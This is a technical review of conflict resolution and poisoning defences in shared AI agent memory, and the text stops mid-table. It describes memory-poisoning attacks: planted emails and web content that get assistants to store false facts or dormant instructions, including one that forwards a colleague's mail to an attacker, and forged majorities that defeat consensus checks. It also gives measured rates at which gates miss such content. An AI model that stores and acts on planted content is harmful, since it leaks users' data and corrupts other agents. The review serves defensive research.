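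When two facts contradict each other, TOKI applies one of four operators. Each operator requires a certain isolation level, a database setting that limits how much simultaneous transactions can interfere with one another.

| Operator | How it chooses | Required isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Last writer wins | The later write | Read committed: transactions see only committed data |
| Evidence-weighted | The higher confidence | Snapshot: each transaction works from a fixed view |
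| Await confirmation | An answer from outside, such as a clinician's | Read committed, plus a recorded reply |
| Per-rule policy | A rule written in advance | Serializable for the rule table: as if transactions ran one at a time |

Every operator also writes an audit row that records the losing fact's provenance and which operator rejected it. Ordinary searches exclude these rows. If region B turns out to be wrong, a reviewer can still see where region A came from.

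TOKI also deals with a problem that arises when a language model acts as the judge. Asked twice about the same contradiction, a model may choose different winners. If it chooses region A with probability p, two separate runs disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

which is 18% when p is 0.9. TOKI therefore logs the verdict, along with the evidence and the model's settings, before it commits the result. If the question comes up again with the same evidence and settings, TOKI reads the log instead of asking the model. In Wang's test, the logged version gave the same winner in all 245 pairs of trials, while five versions without a log disagreed in 17% to 20% of pairs on average. A log makes a verdict repeatable but not correct, so an initial mistake would be repeated too.

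Wang examined six other agent-memory systems and found that each allowed at least one of three failures: inconsistent verdicts, loss of the overwritten fact, or a stored answer that no longer matches the confidence scores behind it. TOKI had none of these failures, as expected, because Wang defined them and designed TOKI to prevent them. Comparisons between TOKI and three of the systems used 50 ordinary questions in total, too few to show a difference in accuracy.

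### When the duplicate filter runs first

These rules can settle a conflict only if both claims reach them. Margalit and colleagues tested this on their own live service, MemClaw. They prepared 100 facts, each with two conflicting values, and submitted each pair twice, once with a short delay between the two writes and once simultaneously, for 200 runs and 400 writes.

MemClaw's duplicate filter rejected 206 of the writes. MemClaw detected a contradiction in 98 of the 200 runs. Both writes reached the store in 90 runs, and MemClaw resolved all 90 by marking the older entry as outdated and linking the newer one to it. In the other eight runs where it detected a contradiction, only one write reached the store, but it superseded an entry from the other run of the same fact.

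The contradiction detector therefore worked whenever it received both claims. The problem was that MemClaw looks for contradictions in the background, only after it has accepted a write. Before accepting a write, it compares the text with existing entries and rejects anything too similar. Since "billing runs in region B" is almost the same text as "billing runs in region A", this filter can reject the update. The store then keeps region A, and the fifth agent gets an error that labels its correction a duplicate.

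It is unclear how often this would happen in ordinary use. The test sentences came from only 20 templates, and the filter rejected the first and second writes of a pair about equally often. Repetitive test data therefore probably caused some of the rejections, and Margalit and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

They propose that the service either check the structured fields for a contradiction before it looks for duplicates, or allow more similarity when a write includes those fields. TOKI's write path takes a third approach. It treats a write as a duplicate only if the value is also the same, so region B could never count as a duplicate of region A.

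The checks also take time. MemClaw's median write took 1.84 seconds, while 5% of writes took more than 4.86 seconds and 1% took more than 19.3 seconds. These times include all the processing MemClaw does before it accepts an entry. TOKI's evidence-weighted operator, which calls no language model, took about 4 milliseconds in a test on one machine.

MemClaw took up to about six seconds after a write to mark the older entry as outdated. In a separate test with eight facts, other agents could find a new entry in their first search after the write. An agent may therefore find both regions listed as current for a few seconds. Keeping the new entry in staging until the contradiction check has finished would prevent this, but other agents would wait longer for the entry.

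### What a reviewer needs to see

Some conflicts will still need a person or a separate model to decide. Showing only "region A" and "region B" would not be enough, because the reviewer could not tell an error from a move or a difference in scope. The failures described so far suggest that the reviewer should have:

- both statements in full, with the original passages, in case a summary dropped a condition;
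- the time of each observation, the time of each write, and the period each claim covers;
- each claim's source and lineage, with copies merged, so that the four entries for region A appear as one observation;
- the rule that sent the case to review and any earlier rejected attempts, which would reveal a retry;
- the entries, plans and actions that depend on either claim.

The reviewer should also be able to keep both entries with dates, restore a missing condition, or mark the location as unknown, because choosing one entry may not be the right decision.

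If a language model does the review, the wording of the question can affect whether it catches an outdated belief. In the STALE tests, Gemini-3.1-pro recognised 92% of outdated beliefs about the same attribute when asked directly, but corrected only 30% when the question was worded as if the old belief were true. "Where does billing run, given these two reports?" is therefore a better question than "Billing runs in region A; is this new report wrong?"

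### Withdrawing an entry and what came from it

Revocation has to go further than superseding an entry that was once true, because a revoked entry was never true and anything agents derived from it may also be false.

MemTX follows the recorded links from the revoked entry to everything derived from it, directly or through other entries. Its next step depends on the type of record.

| Derived record | What MemTX does | Example |
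|---|---|---|
| Another belief | Revokes it | A restatement that names the first entry as its parent |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantines it until an agent rebuilds it from the surviving sources | A nightly summary of where services run |
| Reversible action | Logs that someone must undo it | A change to a dashboard |
| Irreversible action | Logs it as a leaked effect | A restart in region A |

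MemTX records that an action needs undoing but does not undo it. It also leaves the agents to rebuild withdrawn entries. In two of the hardened test cases, which had the longest chains of derived entries, MemTX withdrew everything it should have, but the scripted agents did not produce a correct replacement within the allotted steps.

Revoking every derived belief can remove true ones. For example, an entry that combined the log line with a reliable reading from the cloud provider would also be revoked. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, take a more cautious approach, which they trace to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Those programs recorded the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when those reasons failed.

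When newer evidence replaces an entry, PACMI gives each dependent record a status instead of removing it. Suppose the entry placing billing in region A supports the claim that billing depends on region A's network, and an agent has used that claim to schedule maintenance. When billing moves, that entry becomes "superseded", the network claim "needs verification", and the maintenance decision becomes "historical only". All three stay available for questions about the past.

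An unrelated entry, such as "the invoice archive is in region A", stays active because nothing links it to the billing entry. If the system invalidated entries by similarity, it might invalidate this one because its wording is close to that of the billing entry.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. The system answered 3 of the 300 questions wrongly, and 11 when it did not pass changes on to dependent entries, but the difference was not statistically significant. The benchmark supplied all the links, in a chain of the same shape every time, so the test shows that PACMI follows links correctly, but not that it can find them in ordinary memory.

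### Plans made from an old entry

A plan can stay out of date even after the store has corrected the entry it was based on. Suppose an agent planned yesterday to restart billing in region A, and the store now lists billing in region B. Another agent that retrieves the latest versions of both the plan and the location will still restart billing in region A if it follows the plan.

*Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) proposes a remedy called PlanFence, in which each plan carries links to the exact versions of the entries it came from. Before a protected action, PlanFence compares these with the current versions. If any entry has changed, it requests a new plan based on the current entries and checks that too. If the new plan also fails, PlanFence blocks the action.

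In a test of 30 live workflows with five agents, a requirement changed after the planning step. A control that checked only whether the agent's memory was current let the agent act on the old plan every time. All 30 workflows finished correctly with PlanFence, and also with a central store that tracked lineage. PlanFence's check added 143 to 237 milliseconds per action in simulations of a mobile network.

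Conflict detection depends heavily on which versions are recorded. In a further test, S-Bus, the middleware that rejects writes based on outdated reads, detected none of 30 conflicts when one agent took over a plan from another. It detected all 30 once it received the versions the first agent had read, with no change to the check itself.

Because the links stay attached to the plan, PlanFence can catch an old plan that an agent keeps outside the shared store, which a search of the store's own records might miss. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (2026) applies a similar idea to fixes that agents remember for API errors. It attaches a version stamp to each fix so that an agent can discard the fix after the server's data changes.

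### Missing links

All of these repairs depend on recorded lineage. If the second agent's restatement of region A has no recorded parent, other agents can still read it after the store revokes the first agent's entry.

Margalit and colleagues found that MemClaw stores such links reliably. They wrote 50 chains of four entries each and could trace every chain back to its start, with the correct writer at each step and a median delay of 291 milliseconds per step. But the test program supplied the links, so the result doesn't show whether agents would. In earlier runs, the team lost parts of some chains because the program exceeded the service's limit of ten writes per second, so a rejected write can break the lineage.

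Chen and colleagues have the application record every entry that it places in the model's context when the model makes a plan, instead of relying on the model to declare which entries it used. The record will include some entries that had no influence on the plan, but for PlanFence the only drawback is an occasional unnecessary replan or blocked action.

Even this record covers only what passes through the application. If the second agent learned about region A from a message the application did not log, its entry would have no link to the first one, and neither MemTX nor PlanFence would connect them.

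## How the controls hold up against deliberate poisoning

A gate's false admission rate on honest mistakes is a poor guide to how many planted entries it will admit, because an attacker picks errors that are likely to pass the checks. When the first operations agent misreads a log line about a test copy, the wording and source of its entry are accidental, so one of the checks may catch it.

The attacker can also write an entry that does harm only much later. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some attacks changed the agent's behaviour slowly, and others took effect only after a trigger. Both kinds could get past evaluations of single steps because the effects appeared only in later interactions.

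Poisoned entries often look harmless when a checker reads them alone. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark in which detectors based on language models missed 66% of poisoned entries. It gives the example of a note to prioritize urgent-looking emails, which is usually sensible advice but is harmful when the email is a phishing attempt.

### The access an attacker needs

Write permissions stop an attacker from writing to the store directly. In many recent attacks, the attacker instead induces an authorized agent to write to it.

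In 2025, Shen Dong and colleagues published MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user account on a system whose users share a memory. They reported that over 95% of injections succeeded and that, on most datasets, over 70% of attacks produced the wrong result the attacker wanted.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) assumes an attacker with even less access, who can only send an email or a calendar invitation to someone whose AI assistant reads the inbox. Across five memory systems and four models, the assistants saved the planted content in about 98% of cases, and it later changed their behaviour in about 60%. In one scenario, the assistant sends a colleague's mail to the attacker's address.

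How freely an agent writes to memory greatly affects how often planted content gets in. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) planted content in material that two agents running on the same model, OpenClaw and HERMES, read during ordinary tasks. The content reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on HERMES, which has a looser rule about what to save. The gap was widest for false statements that contained no instruction, which reached memory in 8% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES.

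The two agents also read memory differently. OpenClaw searches its memory only when it decides to, and a planted entry affected a later session in 17% of cases. HERMES loads its memory into every session, and a planted entry had an effect in 65% of cases. Multiplying the write and read rates for each type of attack, then averaging the results, gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES. A narrower rule about what agents may save, which Dash and colleagues call the simplest first line of defence, may therefore prevent much of the poisoning before any candidate entry reaches a gate.

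### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Researchers have also poisoned the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming agent. Cisco's researchers disclosed the method, called MemoryTrap, and a fix followed. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco researcher Idan Habler says that a single poisoned memory object could spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task).

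Habler calls one part of the problem "trust laundering", in which untrusted data mixes with trusted data and later passes for it. The same thing would happen in the billing case if the first agent copied a planted log line into shared memory, because the next reader would see it as a note from another agent. He advises scanning data whenever it passes between agents, recording where every memory came from and when it expires, and having a procedure ready for quarantining bad entries quickly.

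Attackers do not seem to have adopted memory poisoning broadly yet, and the demonstrations have come mainly from researchers. This was the view of David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, as reported in November 2026 in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026). The evidence below comes from experiments. Some real attacks may have gone unnoticed, since the harm can appear weeks after the write.

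### MINJA against a store with correct entries

MINJA's high success rates came from tests in which the agent's memory held little besides the injected records. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) tested the attack under more realistic conditions. The target was an agent that answers questions about hospital records and uses one memory for all staff. The attacker tried to make a question about one patient return another patient's data.

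With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers put six correct entries in memory before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama. On Llama, the planted entries still entered memory almost every time, but the correct ones outweighed them.

The protection weakened when the agent retrieved ten memory entries per question instead of three. The attack success rate rose again, to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27% on Llama. The store held only about ten entries at that point, so the agent read nearly all of them, including any the attacker had planted.

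Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be much harder against a real hospital's system with millions of records. That may be too optimistic, because the entries that helped were those about the same patient, and a newly admitted patient has none. The test also used only one pair of patients, but it suggests that correct entries are themselves a defence. If so, a gate that rejects too many true candidates makes the store easier to poison.

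### Scoring each candidate for trust

Sunil and colleagues also built a gate that gives each candidate memory a trust score between 0 and 1. The score combines pattern matching, checks on the agent's code and a language model's judgment. With GPT-4o-mini, the gate rejected all 23 candidates that reached it, including harmless ones. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it admitted 82 of 151 candidates, and 54 of those 82 (66%) were planted.

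Every admitted entry had a score of exactly 1.0. The system was supposed to filter out low-trust entries again at retrieval, but this second check would have removed none of them because it relied on the same score. The two checks failed together, as validators with a shared source of error do. Part of the score came from comparing the agent's answers with the dataset's correct ones, an advantage the gate would not have in a live system.

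Torres and colleagues had more success with AM-Sentry, a gate with three levels of strictness. The lowest level only asks a language model whether the candidate will be useful. The middle level has the model score four fields, which are the candidate's origin o, trustworthiness r, type t and usefulness u. It then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t(1 − o)

and admits the candidate if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. V is meant to measure how much harm the entry could do. The type t is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact, so V is always 0 for a fact, whatever its origin. This formula can stop planted instructions but not a planted claim that billing runs in region A. The middle level still admitted at least 70% of planted entries on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

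At the strictest level, a model checks each candidate entry against a seven-point checklist, which covers the entry's source, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. The model rejects an entry outright if it could redirect messages, leak information or enable unauthorised actions. A second model then looks for signs that the entry's text has manipulated the first. This level admitted 15% of planted entries on average with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the checklist.

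AM-Sentry can screen memories again when the agent retrieves them. With both checks in place, fewer than 12% of attacks changed the agent's behaviour on the three stronger models, and 20% did on Llama. The checks made the agent only slightly less useful. In a simulated working week of emails and meetings, scores for how closely answers matched the reference fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models, although Llama also blocked many legitimate memories.

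The attackers in these tests did not know about AM-Sentry or adapt to it, so a determined attacker would probably achieve an admission rate higher than 15%.

Existing detectors for prompt injection, the insertion of hostile instructions into text that a model reads, look for commands, so they can miss planted facts, which contain none. Torres and colleagues found that one detector, PromptArmor, caught 85% of planted entries phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as information. In tests by Dash and colleagues, PromptArmor caught 84% of attacks with recognisable markers and 43% of those without, and adapting it to memory poisoning did not help.

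### SAGE-Mem and the demand for independent support

A gate can also require a second observation, regardless of how trustworthy a candidate sounds. *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, presents SAGE-Mem, which keeps evidence separate from belief. The system can store any observation as evidence, but promotes it to belief only when it has enough independent support and nothing conflicts with it. These rules resemble the staging and lineage rules described earlier, applied to agents that read images as well as text.

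Pandey tested SAGE-Mem on long conversations with planted content and compared it with MMA, a defence that works only at retrieval. The write attack rate is the share of planted candidates that the store admits, and the retrieval attack rate is how often searches return planted content. Benign completion is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes while under attack.

| System | Write attack rate | Retrieval attack rate | Benign completion |
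|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 100% | 15.8% | 65.5% |
| RSum | 0.4% | 0.8% | 41.0% |
| SAGE-Mem | 0.4% | at most 0.2% | 41.8% |

MMA admits everything but keeps most of the planted content out of the search results. SAGE-Mem removes nearly all of the rest, but the agent completes about a third fewer legitimate tasks. The abstract of *Before It Persists* gives slightly different figures for this trade-off, 0.460 against 0.642. RSum, a simpler baseline, did almost as well as SAGE-Mem, so the test doesn't show that requiring independence improves much on simpler strict controls.

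Web browsing was harder to protect, with SAGE-Mem's write attack rate at 25.5% and its retrieval attack rate at 56.4% across five kinds of attack. A stricter version for browsing, BrowseGuard-Extended, cut these to 3.7% and 36.9%, but benign completion fell from 19.8% to 9.5%. Even a few poisoned entries that get past the controls can apparently surface in many searches.

In a narrower test, in which attackers tried to overwrite a correct answer, BrowseGuard blocked all 388 attempts. The agent completed 15.5% of benign tasks under attack and 16.0% without one, but with a baseline that low, the completion rate had little room to fall. Pandey, the paper's only author, works for Mem0, a company that sells agent memory, so another team needs to confirm the results.

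Requiring independent support also assumes that the attacker controls only one source. Someone who can write to the billing log can't easily change what the cloud provider reports, but someone who plants a claim on one web page may also control the second page used to check it.

### Three levels of attack in MemPoison

All of these gates judge a candidate at the time of writing, when the harm may not be visible yet. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, measured how much this matters with 1,227 hand-checked cases and ten models. They sort attacks into three levels:

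- Level 1 is a single entry that is harmful on its own, such as a false report that a service has moved to the attacker's address.
- Level 2 consists of several entries that each look plausible and mislead the agent only when it reads them together.
- Level 3 is an entry that lies dormant until a certain kind of task comes up, such as the month-end report.

The table shows how often the agent ended up doing what the attacker wanted under six of the conditions they compared.

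| Defence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Language model as judge at the write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Consistency check at the write | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Mixed defence | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check cut Level 1 attacks by 89%, but Level 2 by only 56% and Level 3 by 64%. Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot. When an entry is written, the gate has no access to the later entries that will complete a Level 2 attack or the task that will trigger a Level 3 attack. It must either admit entries that look harmless or block them along with the harmless entries they resemble.

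The figures also show that the blind spot is only partial. A language model that judged entries as they were written did better against dormant attacks than the consistency check, perhaps because a standing instruction can be recognised before anything triggers it. Level 2 attacks fail if the search misses even one of their entries, which probably explains why ranking by source reliability worked so well against them and hardly at all against the others. The mixed defence, which combined a write check with retrieval ranking and a filter for unusual entries, worked best at every level.

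Content that entered memory through tool outputs or messages from other agents corrupted behaviour more often than content from users. A store that several agents share depends heavily on these two routes.

Without an attack, the defences seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.7% with the consistency check. But those runs left out the planted entry, so they don't show how the check would treat a true report that a service had moved, which can look just like a Level 1 attack. Forcepoint, a security company, proposes holding a conflicting new memory until the user confirms it, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. This keeps the true report from being discarded, but the user has to answer a question.

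### Comparing memories when an agent reads them

A-MemGuard, the defence that Wei and colleagues designed, checks memories at retrieval, when the task is known. It works as follows.

1. The agent receives a task and retrieves several related memories.
2. For each memory separately, the model writes out how it would reason from that memory to an answer. A-MemGuard reduces this to a chain of entities and relations, called a reasoning path.
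3. A-MemGuard scores how far each path diverges from the others and drops any memory whose path exceeds a threshold.
4. It saves the rejected path as a "lesson" in a separate memory. If the agent's next plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to revise the plan before it acts.

The note about urgent-looking emails shows why this can work. Checking the note alone would not flag it. When a phishing email arrives, the path from the note leads the agent to favour that email, but the paths from its other memories do not, and this difference exposes the note.

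Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cut attack success by over 95% overall, and by over 97% on an agent that handles hospital records. Against attacks that enter through ordinary queries and build on their own results, the cut was over 60%. A-MemGuard also kept the highest accuracy on harmless tasks of all the defences they compared. (An independent test of it belongs with the experiments on running teams of agents.)

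These results depend on most of the memory being sound. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack that defeats A-MemGuard by making forged entries the majority, so that they become the consensus. The paper's defence, SENTINEL, is designed to check the provenance of entries, trace how untrusted input spreads, and look for the structure of forged reasoning, rather than rely on a consensus among memories.

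In the billing case, a false majority forms without an attacker. The sixth agent retrieves four entries for region A, all from one log line, and one for region B. A-MemGuard compares entries without merging copies, so it would probably drop the one for region B. It could then save the path to region B as a lesson and steer later agents away from the right answer. Merging entries by lineage before the comparison would leave one on each side and no consensus.

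A-MemGuard also needs multiple records to compare. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on memory formation, adapted it to a different memory design and had to skip the check whenever there was only one record. Torres and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for stores of plain facts because these don't produce reasoning paths that can be compared.

### Where each attack can be stopped

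A write control can check who submitted a candidate, where it came from and what the store already holds. It can then refuse writers without credentials, stop most Level 1 entries, and keep single-source claims in staging until a second source supports them. It can also bar outside sources from adding standing instructions, however reasonable they sound, since a product manual or a customer's email should not determine whom an agent copies on its mail. That rule would block some dormant attacks before they entered the store.

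Level 2 attacks need a check at retrieval, because the entries combine only at that point. Provenance also helps, since several fragments from one writer within a short time are suspicious even if each is plausible. *MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) uses this kind of information to detect coordinated poisoning at retrieval. An attacker who can forge provenance records escapes such a check, just as forged labels defeated the gate in *Structural Write-Path Control for Non-Formation in Agent Persistent Memory*.

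A false fact that arrives through a trusted source, contradicts nothing and reads like any other entry can pass both checks. The remaining chance to catch it is just before an agent acts on it. The sixth agent can ask the cloud provider where the service is running before it restarts billing, and an assistant can look up a colleague's new address in the company directory before it sends a contract there. MemTX's action gate makes no such check. The check has to verify the particular fact that the action depends on, using a source outside the memory.

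If an attack succeeds anyway, revocation can undo much of its later effect. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted entries from what the agent retrieved, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses became correct again. For Level 2 attacks, they had to remove all the fragments together. They knew which fragments to remove, but an operator would have to find them through the provenance records.

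## What admission rules do in a running team of agents

Most of the tests described so far gave a gate a fixed set of candidates and counted its mistakes. In a running team, each decision also affects later candidates, because agents read what the gate admits and may write it back to memory in their own words. Qi and colleagues planned an experiment on the harm that follows a wrong admission but did not run it.

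*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* reports such an experiment. It introduces the Correlated Promotion Benchmark (CPB, September 2026), where "promotion" means admission. CPB has a fixed test set, CPB-Static, and a live part, CPB-Live, in which six agents share a store.

### The fixed test set

CPB-Static has 1,200 cases: 600 for training, 200 for tuning and 400 for the final test. Each case presents a claim with evidence from six agents. The researchers took verdicts on the claims from public fact-checking collections, and examples of copied and independent sources from Wikipedia's citations. They then wrote the agents' observations around this material.

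An admission rule can admit a claim, request more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain. A fixed formula determines the correct action, and it admits a supported claim only if at least two independent sources back it. The researchers recorded a digital fingerprint of the 400 test cases before the evaluation, so that nobody could change them unnoticed. An earlier audit of 120 frozen cases found two errors in how the software assembled them, so the team rebuilt the set and froze it again.

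The best hand-written rule chose the correct action in 36.8% of the test cases. Two simple statistical models, trained on the 600 training cases, did so in 64.5% and 65.3%. The evidence therefore contains much information that the rules don't use, although the models had the advantage of learning from the formula's answers. The models also need all the evidence in a case at once, which a live store doesn't have when a single candidate arrives.

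Language models acting as judges chose correctly in 41% to 48% of cases. Claude Opus 5 admitted only 7.7% of the claims it should have withheld, compared with 22.8% to 28.5% for three smaller models. However, Opus 5 had the lowest overall accuracy of the four because it kept 54% of all claims private.

### Six agents and one logged store

CPB-Live runs for six rounds. In each round, the agents read their assigned sources and the current contents of the store. They then propose one-sentence claims and list the sources and shared entries behind each one. An admission rule determines which claims are admitted, and all the agents can read those claims from the next round on.

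The store logs every read and write. The researchers also fix in advance which sources copy from which, so they know the sources' true lineage regardless of what the agents declare. The admission rule has no access to the lineage or the log. A separate consumer, with no sources of its own, reads the store during the run and uses it to answer a question in the sixth round.

In one run, the question is who heads a fictional county board. In round 2, one agent reads on the web that the Croften board has appointed Petra Kyle, while another reads that it has appointed Maro Dain. In round 4, a third agent receives a register document that confirms Kyle's appointment. If the rule has admitted the claim about Dain into shared memory, the consumer may repeat it.

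The Croften run is an example of concurrent conflict, one of four types of scenario. The others are:

- correlated agreement, where one agent receives a fact and, in half the scenarios, a second agent receives independent support for it;
- mixed, where a later report makes sense only with an earlier background fact;
- dual source, where one agent receives two sources for the same claim in the same round.

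Each model family ran 100 configurations. Sixty came from the first three types, including ten that repeated a scenario with the order of arrival swapped. The other 40 were dual-source runs, ten for each of four pairings: a true claim with an independent restatement, a false claim with a word-for-word copy, a false claim with a reworded copy from the web, and a false claim with a reworded copy labelled as an official document.

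Three of the families are small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B). The fourth is Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 5. The researchers invented every scenario, so they know what is true and who copied whom. The results show how the rules respond to these situations, but not how often they arise in practice.

### Admission, damage and adoption

For each rule, the researchers report the false and true admission rates, along with three measures of what happens after admission. Damage is the number of consumer reads made while the store held a false entry, given here as a share of the number when every candidate is admitted. Adoption is the share of runs in which the consumer's final answer states the false value. Correctness is the share of runs in which the final answer states the true value, counting only runs that have one.

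Claude Opus 5 labeled each candidate as asserting either the true or the false claim. On a sample of 120, two people who had not seen the labels agreed with them 87% and 88% of the time. A simpler rule graded the consumer's answers and missed some false ones that expressed the value differently, such as "20 percent" for "a fifth", so the adoption figures are slightly low. Correcting for this changed the figures by at most three percentage points.

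Each cell in the first table gives the false admission rate, then the true admission rate.

| Rule | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-all | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Majority vote | 100% / 96.4% | 64.9% / 45.9% | 10.8% / 10.0% | 67.2% / 52.9% |
| Model judge | 100% / 100% | 98.8% / 97.5% | 32.5% / 32.3% | 47.3% / 43.5% |
| Independence rule | 30.6% / 12.7% | 25.8% / 12.3% | 11.9% / 5.1% | 25.0% / 10.8% |
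| Source-type gate | 16.1% / 48.1% | 14.5% / 46.3% | 13.7% / 13.3% | 12.0% / 34.8% |

The second table gives adoption, then correctness.

| Rule | Qwen | Gemma | Llama | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share-all | 45% / 65% | 32% / 77% | 47% / 68% | 44% / 73% |
| Majority vote | 45% / 65% | 34% / 62% | 45% / 77% | 41% / 62% |
| Model judge | 45% / 65% | 33% / 68% | 22% / 78% | 19% / 40% |
| Independence rule | 18% / 17% | 11% / 17% | 14% / 17% | 14% / 17% |
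| Source-type gate | 9% / 63% | 6% / 58% | 7% / 65% | 6% / 60% |

Share-all admits every claim. The majority vote is weaker than its name suggests because, in the live test, it admits a claim if one cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it. Most false claims meet that condition.

On Llama, the vote rejected 89% of false candidates, but the damage was still 98% of that under share-all. Llama's agents proposed 735 false candidates over the 100 runs of share-all, compared with 56 to 81 in the other families, and most were restatements that cited no source. The vote rejected those restatements, but one admitted version is enough to expose every later reader. A low false admission rate can therefore be a very poor measure of damage when agents repeat themselves.

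In each family, the judge was the same model as the agents. The Qwen and Gemma judges admitted almost everything. The Llama and Claude judges roughly halved the damage, but they rejected true and false candidates at nearly the same rate. With Claude, the share of correct answers fell from 73% to 40%. The judge's instructions were only a few lines long and did not mention copies, so a more detailed prompt might do better.

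### Why the independence rules rejected so many true claims

In every model family, independence rules admitted a larger share of false candidates than of true ones, even though they are meant to stop copies. On Qwen, they admitted 19 of 62 false candidates and 10 of 79 true ones.

The researchers tested three such rules: a vote that requires two independent sources, the copy-detection method DEPEN, and the "review all correlated" rule from Qi and colleagues. All three found copies with the same text-similarity test, and they made identical decisions on the open models. The experiment therefore mostly tested text similarity, and it provides little evidence about DEPEN's statistics or about lineage that a system has recorded properly.

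The true admission rate is low because the independence rules admitted nothing, true or false, in the correlated-agreement, concurrent-conflict and mixed scenarios. The rules count the sources that a single candidate cites. In these scenarios, supporting sources went to different agents or arrived in different rounds, so a candidate probably cited only one. In the Croften run, the web report and the register document both name Kyle, but the agents that read them would each submit a claim with one source.

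An agent held two sources at once only in the dual-source runs. Ten of these runs paired a true claim with independent support, and with Qwen the rules admitted all ten claims. Another 20 paired a false claim with a reworded copy. The similarity test wrongly counted most of the copies as second sources, and the rules admitted 19 of the false claims.

The finding that independence rules favour false claims depends partly on the mix of runs. With more real corroboration and fewer reworded copies, the rules could have favoured true claims instead. The failure to combine two agents' reports is a more general problem. A system that first groups candidates about the same claim, as GovMem does, might admit many of the true claims that these rules rejected, but CPB-Live did not test that.

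### The source-type gate and its empty store

The source-type gate, which the researchers call the governance rule, admits a claim if it has recent support from a source labelled authoritative and nothing contradicts it. The number of supporting sources doesn't matter. The gate abstains if a contradiction is unresolved and otherwise waits for better evidence. In the Croften run, it would hold back both web reports and admit Kyle once the register document arrived.

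This gate had the best results of the rules tested. It cut damage to 11–15% of the share-all level and adoption to 6–9%. The consumer still gave the correct answer in 58–65% of the runs that had one.

Correctness varied sharply around this average. It was 90% on correlated agreement and on concurrent conflict, but 0% on the mixed scenarios. The gate admitted nothing there in any family, apparently because those scenarios contained no source labelled authoritative. The consumer therefore had an empty store and could only answer "unknown". With Qwen, share-all admitted 15 true claims and 5 false ones in the same scenarios. Much of what an operations agent learns comes from logs and messages that nobody has labelled authoritative, and a gate like this would exclude all of it.

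The low false admission rate also depends on how the researchers labelled their sources. All ten false claims that the gate admitted with Qwen came from the ten runs in which a false copy carried an official label. The rate would have been higher if the researchers had written more runs of that kind.

Four of the nine researchers, including the first author, Xiaoyang Li, also worked on MemTX, which is designed to settle many conflicts by source authority. They did not test MemTX here, but the gate that did best uses the same idea, which the group already favoured. They do report the gate's failures, and MemTX could fail in the same way if an authority label were wrong.

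### A stream of 900 true and 100 false candidates

CPB-Live contains far more false claims than most stores would receive. In a more ordinary stream of 1,000 candidates, 900 true and 100 false, a gate with the Qwen rates would admit about 433 of the true ones (900 × 0.481) and about 16 of the false ones (100 × 0.161).

| Rule | True admitted | False admitted | False share of admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
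| Share-all | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Majority vote | 868 | 100 | 10.3% |
| Independence rule | 114 | 31 | 21% |
| Source-type gate | 433 | 16 | 3.6% |

The independence rule keeps out 69 false entries, but it also keeps out 786 true ones. As a result, the share of false entries in its store is about twice that in a store with no gate. The source-type gate lowers the false share to 3.6%, but it rejects more than half the true candidates.

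A real stream may give quite different figures, because the rates depend on how many false claims arrive with reworded copies, how many carry a wrong label, and how many true claims come from authoritative sources. They also depend on the model. With the Llama rates, the same gate would admit about 120 true candidates and 14 false ones, so about 10% of the admitted candidates would be false, which is no better than share-all.

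Even that comparison can mislead, because the rates count candidates rather than distinct facts. Llama's agents kept proposing the same facts, and the gate rejected most of the repeats. It still admitted enough true facts for the consumer to answer correctly in 65% of runs, slightly more than with Qwen.

### Reworded copies and false labels

The dual-source runs show how small a change gets a false claim past each rule. The table gives adoption for three kinds of copy. The last two rows cover diagnostic versions of the independence rule, both run only on Qwen and Claude.

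| Rule | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy with an official label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share-all | 95% | 85% | 85% |
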